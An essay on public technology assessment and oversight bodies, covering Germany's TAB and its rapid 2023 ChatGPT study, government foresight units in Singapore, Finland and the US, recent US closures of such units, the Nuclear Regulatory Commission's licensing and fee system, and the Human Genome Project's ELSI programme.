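OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 10 February 2023 the Bundestag's education and research committee asked TAB to study it and similar systems, with a focus on schools, universities and vocational training. TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023) announced the study three days later. The committee wanted the results within about two months and published them on 21 April, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The American office usually took much longer.

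Because TAB produced *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023) so quickly, it had no time to commission its usual outside expert reports. Albrecht relied mainly on published literature, attended public events on ChatGPT and held two online workshops, one with colleagues in Karlsruhe and one with staff from other European offices. Because researchers had published little on ChatGPT outside technical questions, he drew more than usual on social media and online news. The aim was to collect knowledge and critical questions quickly, with well-established evidence a lower priority. He stopped gathering material on 24 March, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, with only a few later additions.

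The study explains how language models work and covers possible uses in business, health, journalism, law and public administration, with a longer chapter on education and research. It concludes that the models could partly automate work with text and code, including in industries that earlier automation had barely affected. They could also make translation and simplified texts cheaper, which would help people who struggle with official language.

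Albrecht worries most about reliability. The models often made false statements in fluent prose without sources, so readers could not easily check them, and people tend to accept a machine's output uncritically. He concludes that people could use the models responsibly only when they could judge the quality of the answer or when factual accuracy mattered less. He also expected more disinformation and more convincing phishing, and warned that people without the skills or money to use the systems well might fall behind. Better media education and software that detects AI-written text did not yet seem effective enough as remedies.

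The study also notes that a few wealthy companies were taking over AI development while public research institutions lost importance. The problem is visible in the study's own table of large language models, which gives the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the number of layers and the amount of training text for most of them. All three entries for GPT-4 are question marks because OpenAI had not published the figures and TAB had no way to demand them. TAB also did not run its own tests.

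Some of the report's expectations have held up well. Albrecht listed the connection of language models to other software as a foreseeable development, and today's AI agents work this way. But no chapter is about models that help people build weapons or that escape their developers' control, partly because the committee had asked about technical, social and ethical effects, above all in education.

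TAB's reports usually end with policy options, but this one mostly offers questions for further study because the technology was so new. That was reasonable after ten weeks of work, but it gave members little to vote on.

The committee used the study as the basis for a public hearing with outside experts on 26 April, five days after publication. National newspapers covered the study, and TAB counted 8,862 downloads in 2023, compared with 5,020 for its next most popular publication. The experience also encouraged TAB to introduce a shorter kind of study for urgent subjects.

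Its effect on legislation is much harder to see, and there was little scope for one. Germany's states run its schools and universities, so the Bundestag had limited power over education, the subject it had emphasised. Albrecht thought international measures such as the European Union's planned AI Act were especially suitable for regulating AI itself, but the Bundestag does not write those measures.

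### AI work in 2025 and 2026

Studies in TAB's shorter format have not always been quick. The fusion study began in December 2023 and was due by March 2024, but appeared in January 2025. The ChatGPT study seems to have been quick because the committee had a hearing to prepare and TAB agreed to lower its usual standard of evidence.

TAB (2026) reports that in 2024 and 2025 it completed eight full assessments and six short ones, and published 18 profiles of emerging trends, each about ten pages. AI was the main subject of only a few of these. A short study of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) looked for gaps in the law and possible responses. TAB presented it to the research committee in December 2025, about eight years after the first deepfakes appeared. Another study examined how public employers could analyse staff data without discriminating.

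Some of TAB's newer work is closer to the concerns about frontier AI. One project, still under way at the end of 2025, covers the security risks that arise as AI and biotechnology converge, and how governments could prevent biological weapons from spreading. EPTA's *News from Members* lists a new German project in 2026 on the potential and risks of AI agents. TAB had already published a trend profile of such agents, which described them as an efficient new way to use computers but raised questions of privacy, trust and regulation. TAB intends these profiles to identify subjects for later assessment, and this one seems to have led to the new project.

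Choosing topics is slow, however. By July 2024 members had selected 12 subjects to fill TAB's programme into 2026. Germany held an early election in February 2025, and the members' monthly meetings with TAB resumed only that September. The project on AI in education that included the ChatGPT study was already running in February 2023, and TAB expected to finish it in 2026. Companies had replaced their leading models several times by then, so a parliament that fixes most of its questions two years ahead will sometimes be studying the previous generation of AI.

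Austria's parliament also buys this work from outside, from an institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences that cooperates with the one in Karlsruhe. The two institutes produced a six-page briefing, *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (ÖAW-ITA, 2023), in May 2023 and updated it in November 2024. *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Fischer, Frey et al., 2026), the latest of their general reports on emerging subjects, appeared in May 2026. The European network devoted its 2023 conference to generative AI and its 2024 conference to AI and democracy. Sharing material this way lets very small offices cover more than they could alone.

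### Whether the reports change anything

The German office, TAB, has lasted 36 years and through several changes of government, which is strong evidence against the claim that public interest in this work never lasts. Its survival is much weaker evidence of oversight, because TAB can tell members of parliament that a technology may cause harm but cannot inspect a company's unreleased model, and nobody has to act on its findings. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues cite an earlier scholar's point that technology assessment mostly advises parliaments and does not directly affect who holds power over technological choices.

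That weakness may have helped the offices survive. Edler and Wittmann write in *Technology Policy and Governance* that critics sometimes called technology assessment "technology arrestment" when governments came to see technology mainly as a source of economic growth. An office with the power to delay products would probably attract stronger attacks.

Parliamentary records are a rough measure of whether members use the reports. When the Bundestag considers a report, it usually puts one committee in charge and asks others for their views. The Bundestag's handbook counts 90 such cases between 1991 and March 2022, about three a year, with no clear decline. Committees other than the research committee, such as those for health, agriculture or the economy, led in 51 of these cases, so the reports regularly reach members who work on laws in the relevant field. In 2023, TAB's work also came up in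 two debates of the full Bundestag, six committee presentations and 12 parliamentary papers.

These figures measure attention. A committee can discuss a report and then vote as it would have anyway, and TAB warns that its download figures do not show how closely people engaged with the content. To measure influence on legislation, someone would have to compare bills before and after a report, or ask members what they would have done without it. Even then, members might credit a neutral report for a decision they had already made for party reasons.

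In individual cases, TAB's work has had some influence outside parliament. Its work on recycled materials informed discussions between ministries on a national strategy for reusing resources. Its study of cyberattacks on the food supply led to talks with federal and state authorities, including the national cybersecurity agency. TAB reported both cases itself and does not name a law that changed as a result. Still, the cases suggest that assessments may be useful partly to officials, who have more time than members of parliament to work through a long report.

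## Foresight units inside governments

A foresight unit inside a government starts with how the country's circumstances might change over ten or twenty years and works back to the decisions ministers face now, whereas a parliamentary office usually starts with a technology. The unit writes for ministers and officials, who can act on a warning without waiting for a committee but can also often close the unit without a vote.

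### How a foresight exercise works

The Mont Fleur exercise of 1991–92 is a clear example of the method, although no government ran it. South Africa was negotiating the end of apartheid, and many people feared civil war or economic ruin. Twenty-two South Africans from rival parties, business, trade unions and universities met at a conference centre near Cape Town to work out what might happen over the next ten years. Adam Kahane, a planner from the oil company Shell, led the discussions.

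The first step is usually horizon scanning. Participants then try to work out how the trends and possible shocks they found affect one another. At Mont Fleur, the material included a weak economy and the unfinished talks between the white government and the African National Congress. The group also drew on the experience of other countries, according to the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a study for the British government.

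Participants then separate what they can predict fairly well from what they cannot. Predictable trends, such as a growing population, belong in every scenario. The useful uncertainties are the ones that matter a great deal and could go either way. In many exercises, participants pick two of these and cross them to make a grid of four futures. At Mont Fleur, they instead used a chain of three questions: whether the talks would produce a settlement, whether the transition would be quick and decisive, and whether the new government's economic policies would be sustainable.

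Each "no" led to a different story. In Ostrich, there is no settlement, and the white government refuses to face reality and tries to carry on. In Lame Duck, the transition is slow, and a long-lasting coalition is too weak to govern well and too uncertain to attract investors. In Icarus, a popular government with unsustainable policies spends heavily, enjoys a few good years and then brings the economy down. Answering "yes" to all three questions led to Flight of the Flamingos, in which growth starts slowly and most people gain from it.

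The last step is to test a policy against each story. An invented example is a huge house-building programme paid for with borrowed money. In Ostrich, no government has the public trust to carry it out. In Lame Duck, the coalition partners cannot agree on it. In Icarus, it helps to cause the crash. It works only in Flamingos, at a pace the government can afford. An official who sees this might start with a smaller programme and decide in advance which signs, such as rising inflation, would justify slowing down.

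Nobody has to decide which story is most likely, but the result depends heavily on which uncertainties the participants choose. None of the three questions was about AIDS, which became South Africa's leading cause of death within about ten years.

### Singapore

Singapore's defence ministry began experimenting with scenario planning in the late 1980s, borrowing the method from Shell. In 1995 the government set up a Scenario Planning Office in the Prime Minister's Office, which wrote national scenarios for ministries to use in their own planning. Scenarios suit slow changes better than sudden ones, and after the SARS epidemic of 2003 the government added a horizon-scanning programme, run by its national security staff, that used software to search for early signs of threats.

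The Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, looks for issues that individual ministries are likely to miss, tries out new methods and trains officials from across the civil service. Since 2015 it has been part of the Strategy Group, which coordinates planning across ministries from within the Prime Minister's Office.

That position helps it survive, because its work can reach the people who set priorities for everyone else. Training helps too, since officials take the methods back to their ministries and later rise to senior posts. The system also had a powerful defender in Peter Ho, who had been the top official in the defence ministry and led the civil service from 2005 to 2010.

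But the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so no new government has come in suspicious of a foresight unit it inherited. More than three decades of continuity are therefore little evidence of whether the system could survive a change of power. The centre publishes some of its work, but its advice to ministers is mostly private, so outsiders have trouble judging how often that advice is unwelcome.

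### Finland

The Finnish system has survived many changes of government. It grew out of the deep recession of the early 1990s, which followed the collapse of trade with the Soviet Union. Parliament asked the government for a report on the country's long-term future and in 1993 set up a temporary Committee for the Future to respond to the report. Parliament made the committee permanent in 2000.

Each government must now give parliament one such report per four-year term. The Prime Minister's Office coordinates the work. The committee's 17 members, who come from both government and opposition parties, hear experts and write a reply. Parliament also debates the subject. Between reports, the committee chooses its own topics and assesses technologies, and it belongs to the European network of assessment offices.

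This gives a new prime minister a deadline for the report. The committee's members, some from the prime minister's own party, would notice at once if it did not arrive, because much of their work is responding to it. The practice has continued under prime ministers from the Social Democrats, the Centre Party and the conservative National Coalition.

The practice also requires little of governments. The committee seldom handles bills and controls no budget, so a government can deliver a thoughtful report, listen to the reply and change nothing. That may be partly why no government has ended the practice.

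### The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment

The Office of Net Assessment opened in 1973 to compare American military strength with that of other countries and assess how the balance might shift over the next 20 to 30 years. Andrew Marshall, its first director, stayed until 2015 and served under every president from Nixon to Obama. Most of the office's studies were classified.

On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office's "disestablishment". In a memo obtained by Breaking Defense (*Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, 2025), he moved its civilian staff to other jobs, sent its military staff back to their services and cancelled its research contracts. He also asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office in line with his priorities. Hegseth ordered this closure in a single memo, whereas closing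 Congress's technology office in 1995 had taken months of votes and negotiation.

The Pentagon said it wanted to concentrate resources on the most pressing security challenges. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had written to Hegseth in February that the office was wasting money and failing at its mission, and had asked for the net assessments it had produced since 2007. *Trump Shuts Down Pentagon Office Linked to Russiagate Probe*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, stressed that the office had paid more than $1 million to an FBI source in the 2016 investigation of Donald Trump's campaign.

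Grassley's request was reasonable, because an office that spends public money on secret studies should be able to show at least Congress what it has produced. But poor contract control is a reason to audit an office or replace its managers rather than close it, and the savings from closing this one were tiny. The think tank CNAS (2025) puts the office's staff at about a dozen and its research budget at roughly $20 million, or about one dollar in every 40,000 the Pentagon spends.

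CNAS also credits the office with foreseeing, decades ahead, the return of great-power rivalry and the military challenge from China. In *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, written for a Singaporean think tank, Yang (2025) argues that the closure turns the Pentagon towards short-term concerns and makes it more likely to misjudge China. Washington think tanks have a stake in this dispute because several were likely to lose contracts. The secrecy that frustrated Grassley also prevents outsiders from counting the office's mistakes alongside its successes.

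The office's influence depended on the defence secretary's priorities and relationship with the director, according to a New York Times story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall in the early 2000s. Ashton Carter, the physicist who had written the disputed 1984 paper on missile defence, was defence secretary when Marshall's successor took over, and wanted assessments of near-term threats as well as distant ones. A unit with one important reader can lose most of its influence when that reader is replaced.

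In October 2025 Hegseth restored the office with a smaller budget and a lower rank. The Department of Defense's June list of senior posts (2026) still shows the office and the director's post as disestablished, with no mention of a revival. But that section of the list also covers posts that have lost rank, so a reduced office may well have survived without its old access to the secretary.

In late 2026 Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the future of war, according to a Politico report cited in Vesti.bg's *Мъск поема ключова роля в Пентагона след рязък завой на Хегсет*. Its leaders are Elon Musk, former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Hegseth said the study would identify the capabilities America must master but would not develop new strategies or policies. Musk and Luckey know a great deal about new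 military technology, but their companies also sell it to the Pentagon. A permanent staff with no commercial stake would find it easier to report that a favoured weapon had no future.

### The end of *Global Trends*

The other American closure affected a public report, *Global Trends*. The National Intelligence Council, which brings together the work of the country's intelligence agencies, published it every four or five years from 1997. Each edition covered the next 15 to 20 years, and the council timed it for the start of a presidential term. The council says the aim is to prepare readers for "an array of possible futures" rather than predict a particular one.

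The seventh edition, *Global Trends 2040*, came out in April 2021. It described trends in population, the environment, economics and technology, and five possible worlds, from a revival of democracy to a breakup into rival blocs. It did not test policies against them, since American intelligence agencies are supposed to leave policy to others. It also warned about AI. HSToday's *AI, Augmented Reality Could Expand Terrorists’ Capability for Spectacular Attacks* highlighted a passage on how AI, biotechnology and connected devices might help terrorists attack from a distance.

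The Strategic Futures Group wrote the reports. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, eliminated the group and rejected its draft of the next edition. Her office, ODNI, said in a fact sheet that the group had neglected its purpose and that members of a "deep state" had used it to promote a partisan agenda. ODNI also said the draft violated professional standards of analysis and conflicted with all of the president's national security priorities.

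The charge about standards would be serious if true, but the fact sheet gives no example, and outsiders cannot check it without the draft. Conflict with the president's priorities is a weaker objection, because a report on the next 20 years that always agreed with those priorities would be of little use to the president. Cost does not seem to have been the reason either. The fact sheet estimates savings of between $7 million and $40 million a year for each of four other bodies that Gabbard was cutting or merging, but gives no estimate for the Strategic Futures Group.

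Former officials gave another explanation, according to a New York Times report cited in Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They said the draft's treatment of climate change as a threat had become awkward for an administration that promotes fossil fuels. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, replied to Gabbard in QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that earlier editions had identified the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration.

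The fact sheet also describes a wider shift towards the short term. Gabbard told the intelligence agencies' research funding body to work on near-term gaps instead of long-term concepts "that may or may not be relevant". She also cut back a centre on biological and other weapons, on the grounds that global health was well outside her office's core mission.

The National Intelligence Council itself survived. In March 2026 it prepared the annual threat assessment that ODNI (2026) published, which covers threats to the United States, starting with those at home. A president can use such a report to see what to worry about this year, but it does not replace a study of how the world might look in 2045, and the council no longer has a team whose main job is to write one.

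### Whether foresight works

Many foresight exercises warned of pandemics before 2020. The 2008 *Global Trends* report, for example, described a new, highly contagious respiratory disease that might emerge in a region such as China or South-East Asia and spread worldwide. Yet the School of International Futures found that governments had failed to keep their attention on such warnings, work them into policy or act on them.

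American defence planning is a similar case. Bob Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking official from 2014 to 2017, warned that the country was losing the ability to make weapons in large numbers and was unprepared for wars fought with cheap sensors and guided weapons. He gathered senior officials every two weeks to work on the problem. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Semafor's *‘We’re not keeping up’* described American and allied forces firing million-dollar missiles at $20,000 drones. Work said that the country was still not ready. He had more authority than the head of any foresight unit, so being heard by senior officials was evidently not enough to get the country ready.

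These cases are good evidence that governments ignore warnings, but weaker evidence that foresight units produce better warnings than anyone else. A report that describes dozens of possible developments will get some of them right, and readers remember those afterwards. A fair test would also count the predicted dangers that never came and the shocks that no report mentioned. It would then compare the unit's warnings with what the government would have known without them. Epidemiologists, for example, had been warning about pandemic influenza for decades.

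Showing that foresight changes decisions is just as hard. The School of International Futures looked for evidence and found that policymakers often valued the work, but almost nobody could trace a particular policy to a particular exercise. One reason is that the benefits may come years later, when many other things have changed. The School suggests that foresight helped Singapore recover from the 2008 financial crisis faster than other countries. Singapore also had very large financial reserves and an economy that rebounds quickly when world trade does, so its recovery is a poor test of foresight. The School also cites research linking companies' skill at foresight with their later growth, but good management may explain both.

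The case that Mont Fleur influenced policy is stronger. One participant, Trevor Manuel, became finance minister in 1996 and ran cautious budgets for more than a decade, consistent with the Icarus scenario's warning against overspending. But investors and lenders were also pressing the new government to limit spending, and nobody can say what Manuel would have done without the exercise.

Havas, Schartinger and Weber (2010), in *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making*, distinguish three ways a foresight exercise might matter. It can inform policymakers about a subject, advise them on what to do, or make a policy easier to carry out by giving the people involved a shared view of the problem. Some effects, such as new contacts between experts and officials, appear at once, while new laws and programmes may take years. Many practitioners therefore value the meetings more than the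 final report.

If those practitioners are right, comparing reports with later laws misses much of the benefit, and a government would not get the same benefit from commissioning an outside report as from having its own officials take part. But the argument also makes failure hard to detect, because participants in almost any well-run workshop will learn something and meet useful people. Havas and colleagues acknowledge a "translation problem", in which a group agrees on a vision but its members' organisations do not turn it into decisions. They also note that early enthusiasm for foresight had already given way to scepticism in several countries.

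Foresight units at least cost little. By the reasoning behind the Collingridge example, a unit that costs $20 million a year needs to improve only one large decision in a generation to pay for itself. This assumes that somebody acts on its advice, which is the most doubtful part.

### What makes a foresight system last

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, commissioned the School of International Futures to study what makes foresight last in a government. The School, which advises governments on foresight, compared Canada, Finland, Malaysia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, using published work, interviews and a workshop of practitioners. It concluded that the strength of a single unit matters less than the institutions around it. Officials have to want the work, ministries need some foresight skill of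 their own, and people elsewhere in the state have to expect results.

Its more specific advice falls under four headings:

- **Culture:** Involve policymakers in the exercises, and connect long-term thinking to problems they have now.
- **Processes:** Produce a few regular, prominent reports that give every ministry a common starting point, and use laws where possible to require long-term thinking.
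- **Structures:** Put a unit near the centre of government, support others in the ministries, and involve elected members, auditors and courts.
- **People:** Keep skilled staff inside government, train their successors, and have a visible champion.

No country had all of these features. The United States was the only one of the eight without a central unit, which the School attributed to the size of its government. The study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some interviewees saw a sharp rise in demand for foresight, while others saw governments cutting back long-term planning to deal with the emergency.

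The list is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. All eight countries had some kind of foresight system, and the study did not compare them with a matched group whose systems had disappeared. Features that the eight share may therefore have been common in that group too. The School also earns money by helping organisations use foresight, which gives it a reason to recommend more.

The American closures provide some of the missing comparison. The Office of Net Assessment had skilled staff and a champion for 41 years, and it reported directly to the defence secretary. The Strategic Futures Group produced a regular, prominent report that presidents of both parties had received. None of this protected them from new leaders who distrusted their work. Both units belonged entirely to the executive branch, and neither had anything like the Finnish committee, whose members come from rival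 parties and would have little to respond to if the reports stopped.

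## Nuclear power and the human genome: two cases where governments paid

The US government has spent far more on overseeing nuclear power than on any of the offices described so far. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, had $971.5 million and the equivalent of 2,802 full-time staff in fiscal 2026, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. Adjusted for inflation, that budget is more than 20 times what Congress's Office of Technology Assessment received in its last full year. The NRC has operated under nine presidents since January 1975. The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, made a more modest investment, setting aside a fixed share of its budget for research on the ethical, legal and social consequences of genetics.

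### One commission with two jobs

The US government controlled nuclear technology before a commercial industry existed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government a near monopoly, with no room for commercial use. In 1954 Congress reversed course and passed an act that let companies build reactors, but only with a licence from the AEC. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, attribute the change mostly to Cold War prestige, because officials feared that the Soviet Union would be first with civilian nuclear power.

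Collingridge's dilemma was therefore much less severe than usual. No American company had ever run a power reactor without permission, so requiring a licence did not restrict any existing business. AI companies built their frontier models without asking permission, so a licence would newly restrict products that many people already use.

The 1954 act required the AEC to promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards, while continuing to make nuclear weapons. The AEC offered companies free research in its laboratories and waived charges for the use of nuclear fuel for seven years. Its officials worried about safety because one bad accident could ruin the industry, but they also worried about scaring off investors. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

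The conflict soon affected a decision. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, an experimental design that produces more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC granted the construction permit despite reservations from its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

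### Why Congress split the commission

By the late 1960s critics were attacking the AEC over the warm water that plants discharged into rivers, the radiation limits for people living nearby, and the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor that had lost its normal coolant. After some small-scale tests of emergency cooling failed, the AEC rushed out interim rules in 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Hearings on the rules took 135 days and showed that the agency's own experts disagreed about them. In July 1971 a federal court also said that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act".

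Walker and Wellock point out that the AEC's regulatory staff had often imposed strict requirements over the industry's protests. Few people gave the staff credit, because the same agency was advertising nuclear power as the answer to air pollution.

The White House also wanted a separate regulator. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing plants, and presumably do it faster. Opponents of nuclear power could support the same bill because they wanted a tougher regulator. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The AEC's licensing and safety work went to the NRC, and the rest went to a research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

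The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) reports that the AEC spent $9 million on regulating civilian reactors in 1969, or 3.8 per cent of its combined spending on developing and regulating them. By 1974 this had risen to $54 million, or 14 per cent. The committee still called the regulatory division, which had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff, "weak and undernourished".

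Spending on regulation had grown sixfold before the split, while the number of plants running, under construction or planned had slightly more than doubled. The committee expected the new regulator's operating budget to rise from $54.4 million to $125.4 million in one year, but $53 million of this was for safety research that another part of the AEC had previously managed. Without that research, the expected increase was about a third. The transfer still mattered because the regulator could now choose its own research questions.

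Congress was also preparing for a much larger nuclear industry than the one that developed. The committee cited projections of 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the NRC expects 95 to be operating in fiscal 2027. A government can evidently create a lasting oversight body even when the forecast behind it is wrong by a factor of ten.

### Licences and inspectors

Under the traditional procedure, a company first applies for a permit to build a reactor and later for a licence to run it. NRC engineers check the company's safety analysis, the outside experts review the important cases, and opponents can ask for a hearing. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for one licence covering both steps. In March 2026 the NRC approved another optional route, which relies more heavily on calculating how likely different accidents are (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*).

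The licence gives the NRC leverage that an advisory office, which can only make recommendations, would lack. A company that withholds information or fails to convince the engineers cannot start, and delay costs the company money. After about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the NRC stopped granting operating licences and did not issue another for full-power operation until August 1980.

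The NRC also keeps its own staff inside the plants. GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) traces the practice to a two-year trial that began in June 1974, with two inspectors covering four sites. The commissioners approved the practice after a 1977 study and began with 20 sites. These steps came before the Three Mile Island accident, but the NRC decided only afterward to put at least two inspectors at every site.

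There are now about 150 resident inspectors, according to the NRC, more than the entire permanent staff of the old technology assessment office. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed earlier problems. They walk around without an escort and fetch documents themselves. Plant workers can bring safety concerns to them privately.

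Congress worried early on that inspectors who saw the same people every day would lose their objectivity, and the NRC acknowledged this concern in an early report to Congress. The NRC now moves inspectors after at most seven years, makes them disclose existing relationships with plant staff, and discourages them from attending social events with the people they inspect. These rules reduce the risk, but inspectors still depend on plant employees for much of what they learn.

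The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also showed that the NRC needed someone to compare reports from different plants, which inspectors at individual plants were badly placed to do. The AEC and the NRC had both assumed that a loss of coolant would most likely come from a break in a large pipe. At Three Mile Island a small valve stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The NRC had licensing engineers and its first resident inspectors, but no team whose main job was to look across plants for early signs of trouble. It set up an office to do this after the accident.

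### Who pays the regulator

Nuclear companies pay most of the NRC's costs through user fees, which an agency charges the firms it regulates. A 1952 law allowed agencies to charge for specific services, and in 1986 the NRC added a uniform annual fee for every power reactor. Thirty-one licence holders sued, and the court upheld the fee in 1988 (*Florida Power Light Company v. United States*). A 1990 law then required fees to recover about 100 per cent of the NRC's budget, with a few exceptions (NRC, *Licensee Fee Policy Review*, 1994). The current law keeps the principle but has more exceptions.

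The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) shows how the agency calculates what it must collect in fees. The NRC subtracts $152.6 million from its $971.5 million budget for exempt work, such as helping state regulators and writing rules for new kinds of reactor. After small billing adjustments, it must collect $818.8 million, or 84 per cent of the budget. About $188 million comes from charges for particular services, at a standard rate of $337 an hour, and the remaining $631 million from annual fees. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* puts the annual fee at about $5.6 million for each operating reactor.

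Hourly charges do little to reward slow work in the short run, although critics often complain that they do. President Trump repeated the complaint in his 2025 executive order on the NRC, claiming that long reviews "maximize fees". But Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the annual fees cover whatever the hourly charges do not. If a review takes twice as long, the applicant pays more and the other licence holders pay less, but the NRC's total income hardly changes. A heavy workload could still help the agency argue for a larger budget in later years.

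Fairness is a more serious problem. Besides reactors, the NRC and the states regulate thousands of hospitals, companies and laboratories that use radioactive materials. The NRC told Congress in the 1990s that its general rules served about 23,000 of these users, but it could charge only 7,000 of them because the states licensed the rest. The fees also do not protect the NRC's budget from politics. The administration has asked Congress to cut the budget by $79.1 million in fiscal 2027, to $892.3 million. Most of the savings would go to the companies that the NRC regulates, because it would collect $62.7 million less in fees, while taxpayers would save only $16.5 million.

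### Changes since 2024

Congress began the latest round of changes with the ADVANCE Act, a bipartisan law that President Biden signed in July 2024. The act lowered the hourly fee for companies applying to build advanced reactors and required the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily. In January 2025 the NRC rewrote its mission statement, which now commits the agency to protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

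Trump went much further in May 2025. His order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the NRC to cut staff, rewrite all its regulations and decide on new reactors within 18 months. In it, he argued that the NRC had guarded against remote risks while ignoring the harm from other energy sources, and noted that only two reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

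The order's argument has merit, since a regulator that blocks a safe plant may prolong the use of a dirtier one. But regulation only partly explains the industry's decline. Walker and Wellock report that American utilities ordered no new plants after 1978, so orders stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island and the stricter rules that followed. Cheap natural gas later forced a dozen existing reactors to close.

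Several large changes followed in 2026:

- **Inspections:** On 25 March the NRC voted for changes that, with earlier ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* gives the yearly figures in the staff's plan as 2,018 hours before and 1,245 after. The two resident inspectors per plant remain. On 3 April the NRC also voted to halve the resources for security inspections.
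- **Fees:** In June the NRC capped what it can charge for certain reviews, in order to enforce the new deadlines.
- **Hearings:** A rule published on 3 November sets strict timetables for opponents' challenges, as the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* explains.
- **Outside experts:** A rule published on 17 November would end the advisory committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and narrow its other work. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports that it takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee's chairman supports it.

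The NRC defends the cut in inspections by pointing to 25 years of improving performance and to inspections that rarely found anything. NEI, the industry's trade association, welcomed the change in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*. The record justifies some reduction, but it cannot show how much is safe, since plants may have performed well partly because inspectors kept coming.

The loss of experienced staff is harder to defend. The NRC had funding for the equivalent of 2,921 full-time staff in fiscal 2025, and the administration's 2027 budget request would fund 2,606. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. New recruits cannot quickly replace them, and the agency now has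 to review novel designs faster.

None of this recreates the AEC, since the NRC does not build or subsidise reactors, but another of Trump's 2025 orders comes closer. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reports that the Energy and Defense departments can authorise reactors on federal land with no direct role for the NRC. A department that promotes nuclear power can therefore also approve those reactors, an arrangement Congress ended in 1974.

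### The genome project's fixed share

The Department of Energy was also one of the two American agencies behind the Human Genome Project, because the AEC had long studied how radiation damages genes. The other was the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. In October 1988 James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, became head of NIH's genome office. When asked about ethics at a press conference, he replied, apparently without having consulted anyone, that the project should spend "real money" on such questions.

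The programme became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. NIH first set aside about 3 per cent of its genome budget and soon raised the share to 5 per cent, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993. The Energy Department set aside about 3 per cent. ELSI's funding grew with NIH's genome budget, without anyone having to win a separate vote. NIH's 5 per cent came to about $4 million in 1991 and almost $19 million in 2003.

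Most of the money went through competitive grants to university researchers, including lawyers, philosophers, doctors and social scientists. They studied who should have access to a person's genetic information, how doctors should offer tests, and what volunteers should know before giving DNA. The Energy Department focused more on privacy and education, and paid for school materials and genetics courses for judges.

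Some of the research tested medical practice directly. From 1991, NIH paid for studies on screening people for the gene variants that cause cystic fibrosis, a serious lung disease. Researchers offered tests in different settings and checked who accepted them, what people understood and whether the results caused distress. In 1997, an expert panel convened by NIH recommended offering the test to couples expecting or planning a child, and professional guidelines for doctors followed in 2001.

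### Scholarship without influence?

Critics joked that ELSI was a full-employment programme for bioethicists. In 1992, a committee of the House of Representatives found that the programme could pay for research on genetic discrimination or privacy but had no reliable way to turn the results into policy. Nothing required grant recipients to advise Congress or Congress to consider their advice. The committee called for an independent advisory body.

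NIH and the Energy Department had a joint working group meant to connect research with policy. Its first head was Nancy Wexler, a psychologist whose family carried the gene for Huntington's disease. But the group depended on the agencies for staff and money, and it was never clear how far it could act on its own. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who later chaired it, resigned in 1996 after disputes over its budget and independence, and the agencies soon disbanded it.

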